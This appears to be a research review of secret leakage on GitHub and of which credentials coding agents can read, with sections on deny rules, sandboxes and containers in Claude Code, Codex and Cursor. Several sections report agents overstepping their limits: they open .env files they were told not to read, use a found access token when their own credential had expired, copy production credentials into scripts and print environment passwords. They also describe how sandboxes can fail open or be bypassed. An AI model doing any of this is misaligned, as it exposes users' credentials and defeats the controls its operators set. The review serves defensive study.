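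Owners removed about 6% of the secrets within an hour of their discovery and 19% within 16 days. Meli and colleagues found that none of the owners who removed a secret but kept the repository had rewritten the commit history, so those secrets were still available in old commits.

They also spent three weeks collecting .gitignore files and found 58 more secrets written in them. They attribute this to developers misunderstanding what a .gitignore file does. Developers normally publish .gitignore with the rest of the project, so pasting a key into it makes the key public.

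### Candidates and true secrets

Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) built *SecretBench*, a dataset for testing scanners. They chose 818 public repositories and ran two scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, which flagged 97,479 strings. Two researchers then read every string in context and judged 15,084, about 15%, to be true secrets. The paper's abstract refers to all 97,479 as secrets, so readers can easily quote the wrong number.

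Of the candidates that looked like API keys, 88% were true secrets, compared with 67% for private keys, 21% for passwords, and under 2% for database and server addresses. A survey that counted every match would therefore be fairly accurate for API keys but almost useless for database and server addresses.

The researchers did not test the secrets either. They emailed the people who had committed 200 of them, and 56 replied. Of these, 44 fully agreed with the label, six disagreed and six weren't sure. The researchers picked repositories to cover many kinds of secret, so the dataset can't show how common leaks are on GitHub.

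Basak and colleagues then used SecretBench to compare the precision and recall of nine scanners. Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are true secrets, and recall is the share of true secrets that the scanner finds at least once in a repository.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| GitGuardian's ggshield | 19% | 46% |
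| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |

The benchmark favors Gitleaks and TruffleHog because it contains only strings that at least one of them flagged. A secret that both missed doesn't lower their recall, and if another scanner found it, the comparison would count that as a false alarm. The scanners tested were also versions from 2023 or earlier. The results still show why two surveys of the same code can produce very different totals. Low precision is also a problem in practice because developers who get mostly false alarms tend to stop reading them.

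Language models can use the surrounding text to tell a real key from an example. In *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether strings in GitHub issue reports, where users describe bugs, were real secrets. The best model scored 94% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and their method scored 82% on 178 other repositories. GitHub also uses AI to find passwords in source code, according to *GitHub AI Detects Passwords Hidden in Source Code* (Ticong, 2026).

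### What developers report

For *Pushed by Accident* (2023), Krause, Klemmer and colleagues surveyed 50 freelancers and 59 GitHub users in autumn 2021. Of these 109 developers, 33 (30.3%) reported a past leak. Only ten gave details, one of whom had accidentally pushed a .env file containing all their API keys. Thirty-two respondents said they tried to prevent leaks by blocking secrets from the repository, for instance with .gitignore.

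This figure counts people over their whole careers, so it is not comparable with a share of repositories or commits. It also excludes leaks that the developers never noticed. The researchers got 59 responses from the 5,310 GitHub users they invited. Those who answered may have been more interested in security than those who didn't, or more willing to admit a mistake. Even a random sample of 109 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

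Krause and colleagues also interviewed 14 developers who had experienced a leak. Three of them had taken no preventive measures beforehand.

### GitGuardian's count for 2025

The most widely quoted figures come from GitGuardian, which sells secret detection. Its scanners found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The count includes passwords, private keys and keys in known formats, and most of these secrets have not passed a validity check.

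GitGuardian reran its improved detection on older data so that it could compare years fairly. It had originally reported over six million leaked secrets for 2021 and over 10 million for 2022, in its 2022 and 2023 reports, according to the two papers by Basak and colleagues. It now gives 11 million and 14 million for those years. Comparing totals from old and new editions therefore measures changes in the scanner as well as changes in leaks.

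The number of public commits also grew, by about 43% from 2024 to 1.94 billion in 2025, according to GitGuardian. Secrets grew by only 34%, so the number per 1,000 commits fell slightly, from almost 16 to just under 15. The record total therefore reflects the growth in commits. GitGuardian also found that the number of secrets per repository had stayed stable, and it partly credits GitHub's push protection, which blocks a push if it recognises a key.

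GitGuardian reports a precision of 99% or more for its new false-positive filter, compared with 19% for ggshield in the 2023 comparison. The actual improvement is unclear because the new figure comes from GitGuardian's own evaluation, while the 2023 comparison tested an older version on a benchmark that put ggshield at a disadvantage.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP tool servers, which connect AI models to databases and other services. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when tested. The 24,008 are less than 0.1% of all the secrets it found, but MCP only appeared in late 2024. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. GitGuardian blames setup guides that tell users to put keys directly in the configuration file.

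It advises developers to keep secrets out of these files and to list the files in .gitignore. Listing them in .gitignore would not by itself keep the key from a coding agent.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), a newer survey, counts only secrets that still worked when tested. The company, which makes TruffleHog, searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories from August 2025. In July 2026 it tested the credentials it had found, and the issuing services accepted 543,699 of them. Half of these working credentials had been public for more than two years, and push protection would not have recognised the format of 51.8%.

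This total is about one-fiftieth of GitGuardian's, but the two surveys counted different things. Truffle Security counted secrets that had built up over many years, but it searched only current files, not the commit history, and included only secrets it could test. GitGuardian counted new secrets from a single year, including many that nobody can test automatically. The gap between the totals therefore doesn't show that 98% of GitGuardian's secrets are harmless.

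### What the counts leave out

These scans of public code exclude private repositories, where secrets are more common according to GitGuardian's customer data, and files that nobody has committed. When .gitignore works, there is nothing on GitHub for a scanner to find. The surveys can't show how often ignore rules fail because they record only the failures.

Some committed secrets also escape detection. Scanners repeatedly miss secrets from new services because adding patterns for them takes time. GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in 2025 and warns that keys from new AI companies are more likely to get past push protection. Scanners can also miss passwords that people make up, as in the Claude Code settings files that Apiiro studied.

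Secrets also leak on GitHub outside the code. Ahmed and colleagues found 5,881 in issue reports, where people often paste logs and error messages when asking for help. None of the 50 software practitioners they surveyed used automated tools to look for secrets there. Coding agents have also posted more than 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repositories, in a leak that affected over 300 organisations and included billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). A scanner that reads only text would miss anything shown in those images.

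Most of the ways an agent can read a secret and expose it to the agent's provider leave no trace in the repository. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that repository scanning can't find leaks through output that nobody stores. A low count of leaked secrets on GitHub is therefore not evidence that agents rarely see secrets.

### Whether commits made with agents leak more

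GitGuardian's best-known finding about agents is that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as public commits in general. Others have broadened this claim. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* applies it to AI assistants in general. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, states that the tools doubled the leak rate compared with human developers.

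The doubling is an average for 2025, and the gap had closed by the end of that year:

| Period | Commits co-authored by Claude Code | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 3.2% | 1.5%, all public commits |
| August 2025, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 commits | About 13 per 1,000, human-only commits |
| December 2025 | 13 secrets per 1,000 commits | About the same, human-only commits |

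The comparison group's rate was about 13 per 1,000 in both August and December, so the gap closed because Claude Code's rate fell by more than half.

The table mixes units, as GitGuardian's report does. GitGuardian describes the yearly percentages as the share of commits that contained a secret. But 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is 1.5%, which suggests that the figure is the number of secrets per 100 commits. The two measures differ when a commit contains more than one secret.

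The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent even if they use the same units. A yearly rate of 3.2% equals 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is higher than the worst month's rate and so can't be the average of the monthly rates. The true average should be well below the peak, because more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was down to 13 per 1,000. GitGuardian's methodology section doesn't explain the discrepancy. The monthly series is more informative because it shows the direction of change, but the exact size of the gap over the year is uncertain.

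Commit size could explain much of the gap. From April 2025, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as others, according to GitGuardian. If people and agents leaked equally often per line, a commit twice as long would contain twice as many secrets. GitGuardian is inconsistent about whether the size difference lasted, writing in one passage that Claude Code commits "remain consistently larger" and in another that the sizes had evened out by the end of the year. If the sizes evened out, smaller commits could be the main reason the leak rate fell. If Claude Code commits were still twice as long in December, they contained only about half as many secrets per line as human commits.

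Other research on commit size is mixed. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects, but this comparison covered only 99 commits. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found more changed lines per file in commits by Claude Code and Copilot, but no clear difference for Cursor. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller and more localised. AI-assisted commits are therefore not generally twice as long as human ones, and a fair comparison would have to measure leaks per line.

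The developers and projects also differed. More than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Beginners may be more likely to use an agent, and they might leak more secrets whether or not they use one. But Meli and colleagues had found almost no difference in experience between developers on projects with leaks and those on randomly chosen projects, so inexperience may explain less than expected.

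The kind of code being written can also affect the leak rate. An application built with an agent may connect to many outside services, each with its own key. However, *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and found that people still wrote most of the security-critical configuration, while AI mainly wrote tests, documentation and code that connects existing parts. That division of work would tend to lower the agents' leak rate. A better study would compare the same developers on the same projects, with and without an agent.

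GitGuardian suggests that the fall in Claude Code's rate may partly reflect a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. This is plausible, but the rate peaked in July and August, before that release. Claude Code commits also grew quickly, to 2.16 million in December, so later users may have differed from early ones.

Many AI commits also carry no label. GitGuardian identifies AI commits by the co-author credit, which developers can turn off, so its human-only group must include commits that an agent helped to write. If those commits leaked secrets more often than the others, they would have raised the human rate and made the gap look smaller than it was.

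Labelling is also uneven. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found signs of AI use in only 687 of 3,533 active repositories. Ten repositories accounted for about 41% of the signs, so labelled commits may come disproportionately from a few projects with a policy of disclosing AI use. Claude Code made up 57% of the tools named. Researchers are working on ways to recognise unlabelled commits, and *Agent or Human?* found that the clearest difference was in the commit messages. The typical Claude Code message was 73 words long, and the typical human one was 10.

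Claude Code commits probably contained more secrets in mid-2025, but GitGuardian's data don't show that the agent caused the difference. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and push. Its comparison ends in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the models developers use now.

### Who introduced the secrets

A co-author label can't show whether the agent or the developer put a secret in the code. To find out, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined 4,022 pull requests from five coding agents, including Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor. Two language models checked the lines added to high-risk files, such as build settings and shell scripts, and the team confirmed 272 likely secrets. Of these, 74 were genuine, live credentials. People had introduced 50 of the 74 (67.6%) and agents had introduced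 24.

Pull requests are supposed to give a second person the chance to catch such mistakes, but security tools and human reviewers missed 60 of the 74 before the code was merged. The other 14 prompted a warning.

The result is a share of the secrets in agent workflows, not a leak rate. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many lines people and agents each added to those files. Agents presumably wrote most of the code in their own pull requests, in which case people leaked far more secrets per line. But if people wrote 80% of the relevant lines, agents leaked about twice as many secrets per line as people did.

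The study is also small and covers only certain files, so a secret in ordinary source code would not have counted. Sakib and colleagues' poster doesn't explain how they established that the credentials were live. Still, the study gives more direct evidence about who leaks secrets than GitGuardian's comparison does. A safeguard that stopped only the agents from adding secrets would have prevented at most 24 of these 74 leaks.

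## How many secrets an agent can reach on one machine

Counts of secrets on public GitHub leave out private repositories and uncommitted files. An agent on a developer's laptop can often read both, so those counts are a poor estimate of how many secrets it can reach.

### Present, readable and read

The secrets present on a machine are all the keys and passwords in its files, stored Git histories and environment variables. The readable secrets are those the agent's account can open. The secrets read are those whose text reaches the model during a task.

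Suppose a laptop holds 40 secrets, and 10 of them belong to an administrator account that the developer can't open. An agent running under the developer's account can read the other 30. It may read none of them when asked to correct a date format, but when asked to connect the application to a database, it may open the project's .env file and read the four secrets there.

After the database task, the provider has received four secrets, but an attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can try to get all 30.

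An agent can read a secret without using it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes grading rules for agents that come across other people's credentials. Under the heading "Discovery is not use", the rules exempt an agent that merely reads a file containing one. That exemption is sensible for judging an agent's conduct, but a test scored this way would miss a key that the agent had read and sent to its provider.

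### Private repositories

In 2025, 32.2% of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian's explanation is that developers are less careful when they expect only colleagues to see the code. It also says that internal repositories tend to accumulate the most important credentials, such as those for cloud accounts and databases.

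Carelessness may be only part of the explanation. Many public repositories are small exercises, while a company's internal ones are more likely to be large applications that connect to many services. The result also depends on whose repositories GitGuardian scanned. It found secrets in only 12% of repositories on GitLab servers that their owners had meant to keep private but had left open to the internet by mistake.

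Most developers have several repositories on their laptops. If each repository independently has a chance *p* of containing a secret, the chance that at least one of *n* does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five repositories, that gives 86% at the 32.2% rate and 47% at the 12% rate, compared with 25% at the public rate. The true chance is probably lower, because repositories from one company aren't independent. A team that leaves keys in one project is likely to leave them in others, and a careful team may have none.

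These are percentages of repositories, so they don't show how many secrets each one holds. They also cover only committed code, which leaves out ignored .env files.

In 28% of the internal incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, the secret appeared only in chat, ticket or document apps such as Slack and Jira. Those secrets aren't necessarily on the machine, but an agent with access to these apps through a tool server could read them.

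### What the Shai-Hulud 2 attack collected

The largest set of figures for whole machines comes from data stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack. In November 2025, the attackers added malicious code to npm packages, and the code ran when someone installed one. It collected environment files, searched the machine for other secrets and uploaded what it found to GitHub. GitGuardian later scanned the data from 6,943 machines with its own scanner.

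| What GitGuardian counted | Total | Average per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of secrets | 294,842 | 42 |
| Unique secrets | 33,185 | 4.8 |
| Unique secrets that still worked | At least 3,760 | 0.5 |

According to GitGuardian, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build output, editor settings and tool caches. A rule that hides .env from an agent would leave most of those copies readable. Agent programs that copy .env files into worktrees create more copies.

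GitGuardian counted at least 1,071 GitHub tokens among the secrets that still worked. Depending on its permissions, a token can give access to private repositories that aren't on the machine.

About 59% of the machines were build servers, which compile and test code automatically, so the averages don't describe a typical laptop. GitGuardian gives no separate average for the remaining 2,850 or so machines. Build servers often use tokens that expire when a job ends, which may help explain why only 11% of the unique secrets still worked. Some services create a new virtual machine for each job, so one project could appear in the data as several machines.

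The secrets were also unevenly spread across machines. About 30% of machines held more than ten, and 5% held more than 100, so a small number of machines with very many copies could have raised the average to 42 occurrences.

Secrets shared between machines distort the lower two averages. GitGuardian counts each secret once across the whole dataset in its total of 33,185, so a team key on 20 machines adds one to the total, although an agent on any of the 20 could read it. The spread of secrets across machines suggests that the effect is large. If 5% of the machines held more than 100 secrets each and another 25% held more than ten, those machines alone would hold at least 54,000 secrets. Either many secrets were on more than one machine, or GitGuardian's counts per machine include repeated copies.

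The averages of 4.8 unique secrets and 0.5 working ones are therefore minimums for this sample, apart from any false alarms by the scanner. The malware also did not search agents' memory folders or editors' caches, which is another reason GitGuardian considers its figures very conservative. Owners may also have revoked some secrets between the theft and the test.

The sample is not representative. Every machine in it had installed a malicious npm package, so the data mostly describe people and servers that work with JavaScript. A developer who uses other languages, or whose company keeps production keys off laptops, could have far fewer secrets.

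### What the agent's account can read

The malware would normally have run with the permissions of the account that installed the package, just as a coding agent runs with the permissions of the developer who starts it. An agent running under the same account could therefore have read everything the malware collected. This makes the number of secrets in the Shai-Hulud data a rough minimum for how many an agent could have read on those machines, as well as for how many were present.

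Besides a project's own secret files, an agent may be able to read credentials that other programs keep in fixed places. The examples in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of how agent programs work, are cloud logins, keys for logging in to other computers, and tokens for publishing packages. The study doesn't count these credentials.

In September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues inspected the hosted environment in which their company, Corvic AI, runs code for agents (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). They checked 20 environment variables and 12 places where credentials are commonly stored, and found no secrets. Corvic was testing its own product, which it had designed to keep keys out of that environment, so the result doesn't apply to an ordinary laptop. A similar inventory of a sample of laptops would show how many secrets an agent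 could read there.

### LeakBenchmark

LeakBenchmark is the most direct test of which secrets agents actually read. In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) chose six open-source projects that used different technologies and kinds of credentials. An automated process put realistic fake secrets where each application expected them. Roleke then gave coding agents five tasks in each project and recorded everything the agent programs sent to the model providers.

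The agents were Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.5, and Codex, running GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano. Roleke counted a secret as leaked if it appeared in outgoing traffic, so the test measures which secrets were "read" as the term is used here.

| Task | Secrets sent to the provider |
|---|---|
| Look around the project and help set it up | Every agent sent at least one in every project, on every run |
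| Invent a task for the project and carry it out | Fewer; Claude and GPT-5-nano sent none in one project, but every agent sent at least one in the other five |
| Add a small feature | Similar to the invented task |
| Help set up the project without leaking secrets | Claude sent more than in the first task, GPT-5 somewhat fewer |
| Add a small feature, leak nothing and never open the .env or .yml files | Agents still read some of the forbidden files |

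The first result is the least surprising, because an agent can hardly help configure a project without reading its configuration. The invented task and the small feature are better evidence about ordinary work, where the developer hasn't mentioned settings. The instruction not to leak anything is ambiguous, since a model might interpret it as a ban on publishing secrets but not on opening the files that contain them. Agents still opened .env when explicitly told not to.

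In Canvas, one of the six projects, agents sent only one secret on average, although several were available. Roleke suspects this was because Canvas spreads its secrets over several files. When a project keeps its secrets in one .env file, an agent can get them all with a single read.

LeakBenchmark covers only six projects, two agent programs and three models. That is enough to show that agents read secrets during harmless tasks, but not how often this happens to developers in general. The test is also from October 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced those models several times. Roleke has a commercial interest too, as the article ends by promoting Turtosa, a product that removes secrets from traffic to AI providers. Roleke published the code and data, so others can repeat the test with newer agents.

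The article also claims that providers train on the keys they receive unless the customer has an enterprise plan. The recordings are not evidence for this, because they show only what left the test machine.

### Larger tests of unauthorised actions

Academic researchers have since run much larger tests, but of a broader kind of behavior. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents given harmless tasks took actions that the user had not authorised. It covered 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs across Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A run counted against the agent if it changed something outside the task or read a file that the researchers had marked as sensitive, such as the developer's command history or login keys.

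Depending on the agent and model, between 0.2% and 27.7% of runs included such an action. These rates count deleting and editing as well as reading, so they don't measure how often agents read secrets. They also leave out reads that the task justified, such as opening .env when the task required it, even though the secrets would still reach the provider.

Written limits appear more effective in the same study than in LeakBenchmark, though they don't prevent every unauthorised action. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 15.8% when it didn't.

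A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 combinations of agent and model in 10,000 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of them. One scenario asked for a database migration in a folder that also contained production credentials. All four agents opened the credentials file, and in the paper's example, each one wrote the production database's address and login details into the migration script. Opening the file was fairly natural, since the prompt had told the agents to reuse the existing configuration, but they didn't need to copy the credentials into the script because a reference to the environment variable would have worked.

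The two studies rank the agents very differently, even with the same model:

| Agent, with Sonnet 4.6 | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from the lowest rate in the earlier study to the highest in the later one, but differences in method could account for much of the change. The later study also counted every file that an agent added or deleted without being asked, inserted text that nudged agents toward overstepping, and spent more of its runs on the scenarios that most often provoked it. It describes its results as elicitation rates and warns that normal work would produce lower ones. Neither ranking is a reliable basis for a company's choice of agent.

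### Keys left in the environment

Agents do not always read the secrets they can reach. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, run in October 2026, on how a file of written rules affected four coding agents. The test software accidentally left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment variables. The experiment produced 807 records of individual steps, but an agent printed the keys in only one run, when OpenCode with a DeepSeek model listed its environment variables and exposed all four. No agent used another company's key.

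The programming tasks didn't require those keys, which is probably why the agents left them alone. In another set of tasks, OpenCode's assigned credential had expired and the repository contained a more powerful access token. Without the rules file, OpenCode used that token in all five runs. With the rules file, it tried to use a token it found once, and a filter blocked the request. Five runs per condition are too few to establish a rate, but the contrast with the programming tasks suggests that agents look for secrets mainly when they can't finish a task without one.

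*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, describes a case from November 2026 that fits this explanation. When a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. An ignore rule for the configuration file would not have protected the values in the environment variables.

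This is one case, and there is no count of the sessions in which an assistant found its file missing and did nothing harmful, so it doesn't show how often the harm occurs. TechRadar's headline also cites the assistant's own admission, which is weaker evidence than a log. The article is tagged for AI Scout, a NordLayer product, so a vendor may have supplied the story.

### One developer's sessions

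The closest thing to a measurement of everyday work comes from a single computer. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) analysed all 45 GitHub Copilot agent sessions stored on Khan's workstation from April to October 2026. The sessions were all real work and included more than 20,000 tool calls. Text that looked like a credential appeared in 16 sessions (36%). The researchers were more confident about 208 matches in 11 sessions that had the format of a known type of token. These matches came from only five different tokens.

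A count of matches can be misleading because it includes repeats. Each token appeared about 42 times on average, because the agent repeated it in its messages and put it into commands. Of the 1,326 records with a match, 44 were prompts the developer typed, 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were instructions to tools. None was tool output, where the contents of an opened file would appear. The count therefore measures how often secrets came up in the conversation and could miss a secret that the agent read but never repeated.

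The figure could also be too high, because the broader search included anything that looked like a password assignment, and Khan and K S did not test whether the credentials worked, though they say the affected ones need rotating. One developer at Intel using one agent doesn't represent developers in general, but the study shows that credentials turn up in ordinary sessions without researchers planting them.

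A secret can get into a session without the agent looking for it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from a review of agent logs in which a debugging command listed the programs running on a machine. One program's startup command included an API key, which then stayed in the conversation and went to the provider again with later requests. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that give agents instructions and code for particular jobs. Of the vulnerabilities it found, 73.5% came from debugging messages that printed credentials where the model could read them. This percentage doesn't show how many sessions expose a secret.

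### The missing measurement

The evidence gives only a minimum for the average number of secrets present on a machine, and it covers one unusual group of machines. The safest assumption is that an agent without a sandbox can read nearly everything in the developer's own account, though there is no count of readable secrets on ordinary laptops. Tests show that agents read secrets during harmless tasks and suggest that they do so more often when the task involves configuration, but the tests don't provide a percentage for everyday use.

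You can't estimate how many secrets an agent will read by multiplying the number on the machine by a benchmark's rate, because agents don't open files at random. An agent is far more likely to read the .env file of the project it is working on than an old key in an editor's cache.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* identifies a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions. A useful study would first count the secrets the agent's account can read on a varied sample of work laptops. It would then record what the agent program sends to the provider over several weeks of normal work, and report how many different secrets the program sent per task. The study should report tasks that need a secret separately from those that don't, since only reads in the second group are clearly avoidable.

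Roleke's method shows that recording the traffic is simple enough. Persuading companies to allow it would be harder, because the recordings would contain working keys. Khan and K S avoided this problem by storing only the number of matches, not the text.

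## Controls that do restrict access

A developer can keep a secret from a coding agent by blocking access to the file or by moving the secret somewhere the agent can't reach. Blocking takes less work because the project stays as it is, but it has to cover every way the agent could read the file. Moving the secret takes longer, but it also protects against ways of reading the file that nobody thought of.

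Approval prompts don't do either of these things. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* separate what an agent can touch from when it must ask. A prompt protects a secret only if the person answering it notices what the command will do. UT Austin advises students who approve prompts without reading them to fix the rule that causes the prompts.

### Deny rules in Claude Code

A deny rule names a tool and usually a path or command that the tool may not use. The rule `Read(.env)` blocks reads of any file named .env in the current folder or below it. Claude Code checks these rules before it carries out a tool call, so the block doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic contrasts these rules with instructions in CLAUDE.md, which influence what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

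A deny rule overrides every allow rule, even one that is more specific or in another settings file. Organisations can also put rules in managed settings, which their developers can't override. The University of Vermont's online guide *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* recommends managed deny rules for any path that Claude should never touch.

Anthropic now confirms The Register's January finding that a .claudeignore file has no effect, and tells developers to move the file's entries into deny rules.

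A read rule covers Claude's own file tools, though Anthropic promises only a best effort for some of them, such as search. It also covers files that a developer mentions in a prompt, text that a connected editor shares, and links that lead to the blocked file. Claude Code also applies the rule to common shell commands that print or edit files. Read rules therefore cover more than the read tool, contrary to UT Austin's slides.

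The rule doesn't apply to a program that opens the file itself, such as the application the agent is testing. Claude Code checks the text of a command before running it and can't control what the program does afterwards, so Anthropic doesn't regard its rules for shell commands as a security boundary.

Deny rules are quick to write, but mistakes in them are easy to miss. If a path begins with a slash, its starting point depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a developer's user settings, a rule for `/secrets/**` protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration folder and leaves each project's secrets folder readable. A rule that gives only a filename, such as `.env`, avoids this problem and should also cover copies in worktrees, but it misses files with other names, such as `.env.production`.

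On a machine without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, a mod (a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code) can also approve a call that a deny rule would refuse. Anyone who relies on deny rules there has to trust every mod they install.

### Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox restricts the programs that deny rules miss. Once a developer turns it on, the operating system limits the shell commands Claude runs and any programs those commands start. It checks access when a program tries to open a file, so the command's wording doesn't matter. The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and the Linux environment inside Windows, but not on Windows itself.

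Claude's read tool runs in the agent program, outside the sandbox. According to the University of Vermont, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

Developers therefore need both controls, but they can set them up with one read deny rule. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths in its read deny rules to the sandbox's restrictions. But the read tool can still open a file that a developer has blocked only in the sandbox settings.

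| What tries to open .env | Read deny rule, sandbox off | Blocked only in the sandbox settings | Read deny rule, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's read tool | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| A common file command that names .env | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The application under test, started by Claude | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| A tool server on the same machine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

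The last row is easy to overlook because Anthropic writes on its permissions page that the sandbox blocks "all processes" from accessing a path. Anthropic explains on its sandbox page that the block applies only to shell commands and the programs they start, and that local tool servers run with the developer's full access. A developer can block a tool server's tools entirely with a deny rule.

The sandbox is off by default, and when turned on it still lets commands read most files. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so developers have to name them. A separate setting blocks reads outside the working folders, but a .env file inside the project still needs its own rule.

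If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the retry needs approval from the developer, approval from a classifier, or no approval. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off. Organisations can require both settings for all their developers.

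Sandboxed commands can't write to Claude Code's settings files, so a command can't loosen the rules for the next session.

The sandbox also lets commands connect only to approved network destinations, which helps if a file restriction has missed a secret. This provides some of the confinement that ordinary file permissions lack, but a command can still send data to an approved destination. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox.

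### How Codex and Cursor compare

Codex turns on its sandbox by default and gives local commands no network access. Its older modes mainly limit what it can change, but a newer feature called permission profiles can also block reads. One example in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets Codex edit a project but stops its commands from opening files whose names end in .env. A stricter example blocks access to everything on the disk except the project and the system folders that common tools need.

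Codex's permission profiles were still in beta in July 2026, and they can fail to protect a file in several ways. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains older sandbox settings, Codex normally uses them instead of the profile. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for files that match the profile's patterns before the sandbox starts. It searches only to a depth that the developer sets, so a .env file in a deeper folder could stay readable. OpenAI's example pattern also misses names such as .env.production.

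The profiles cover only commands on the developer's machine, and tool servers have separate controls. Codex handles one kind of failure better than Claude Code because it does not run a command if it can't enforce the profile on that system.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes in the recommended mode, where possible |
| How to keep shell commands out of .env | Read deny rule, with the sandbox on | Deny entry in a permission profile | .cursorignore, with the sandbox on |
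| If the sandbox can't enforce the restriction | Runs commands without a sandbox, unless set to exit | Refuses to run the command | Doesn't apply .cursorignore outside a Git repository |
| Who decides whether a command may leave the sandbox | The developer, a classifier or no one, depending on the mode | The developer, or a reviewer model if turned on | A classifier, in the recommended mode |

A study by the security company NCC Group found that protections vary widely across products and operating systems, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A team that uses several agents has to configure and test each one.

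### Containers, virtual machines and separate accounts

A container gives programs their own view of the disk, limited to the folders someone has made available. If the whole agent program runs in a container, this limit applies to its file tools and local tool servers as well as its shell commands. In *Agentic Coding*, HMCTS, which runs the courts in England and Wales, requires its developers to isolate agents from their other projects by using a dev container, which is a container set up as a programming environment.

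A container normally keeps an agent away from keys in the developer's home folder, but it doesn't necessarily protect the project's .env file, which is usually in the folder the agent needs to work in. Anthropic warns in its secure deployment guide that even read-only access to code can expose credentials, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. A fresh clone also leaves out uncommitted files, but it includes the commit history, which may contain secrets.

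Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes the separation stronger, but that separation still depends on the software that runs the virtual machine.

The agent's own credentials may also be inside the boundary. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a developer switches off Codex's sandbox and relies on a dev container instead, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex. OpenAI recommends that setup only for trusted repositories.

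Anthropic rates the setup effort as minimal for its built-in sandbox on macOS, medium for a dev container and high for a virtual machine. Once set up, a virtual machine can have low overhead. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a lighter option still in research preview, runs the entire Claude Code process inside an operating-system sandbox.

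Running the agent under a separate user account can block both its file tools and its commands through ordinary file permissions, but, as Eve objected, the application itself still needs .env. Codex partly automates this setup on Windows, where its stronger sandbox can run commands under dedicated accounts with few privileges.

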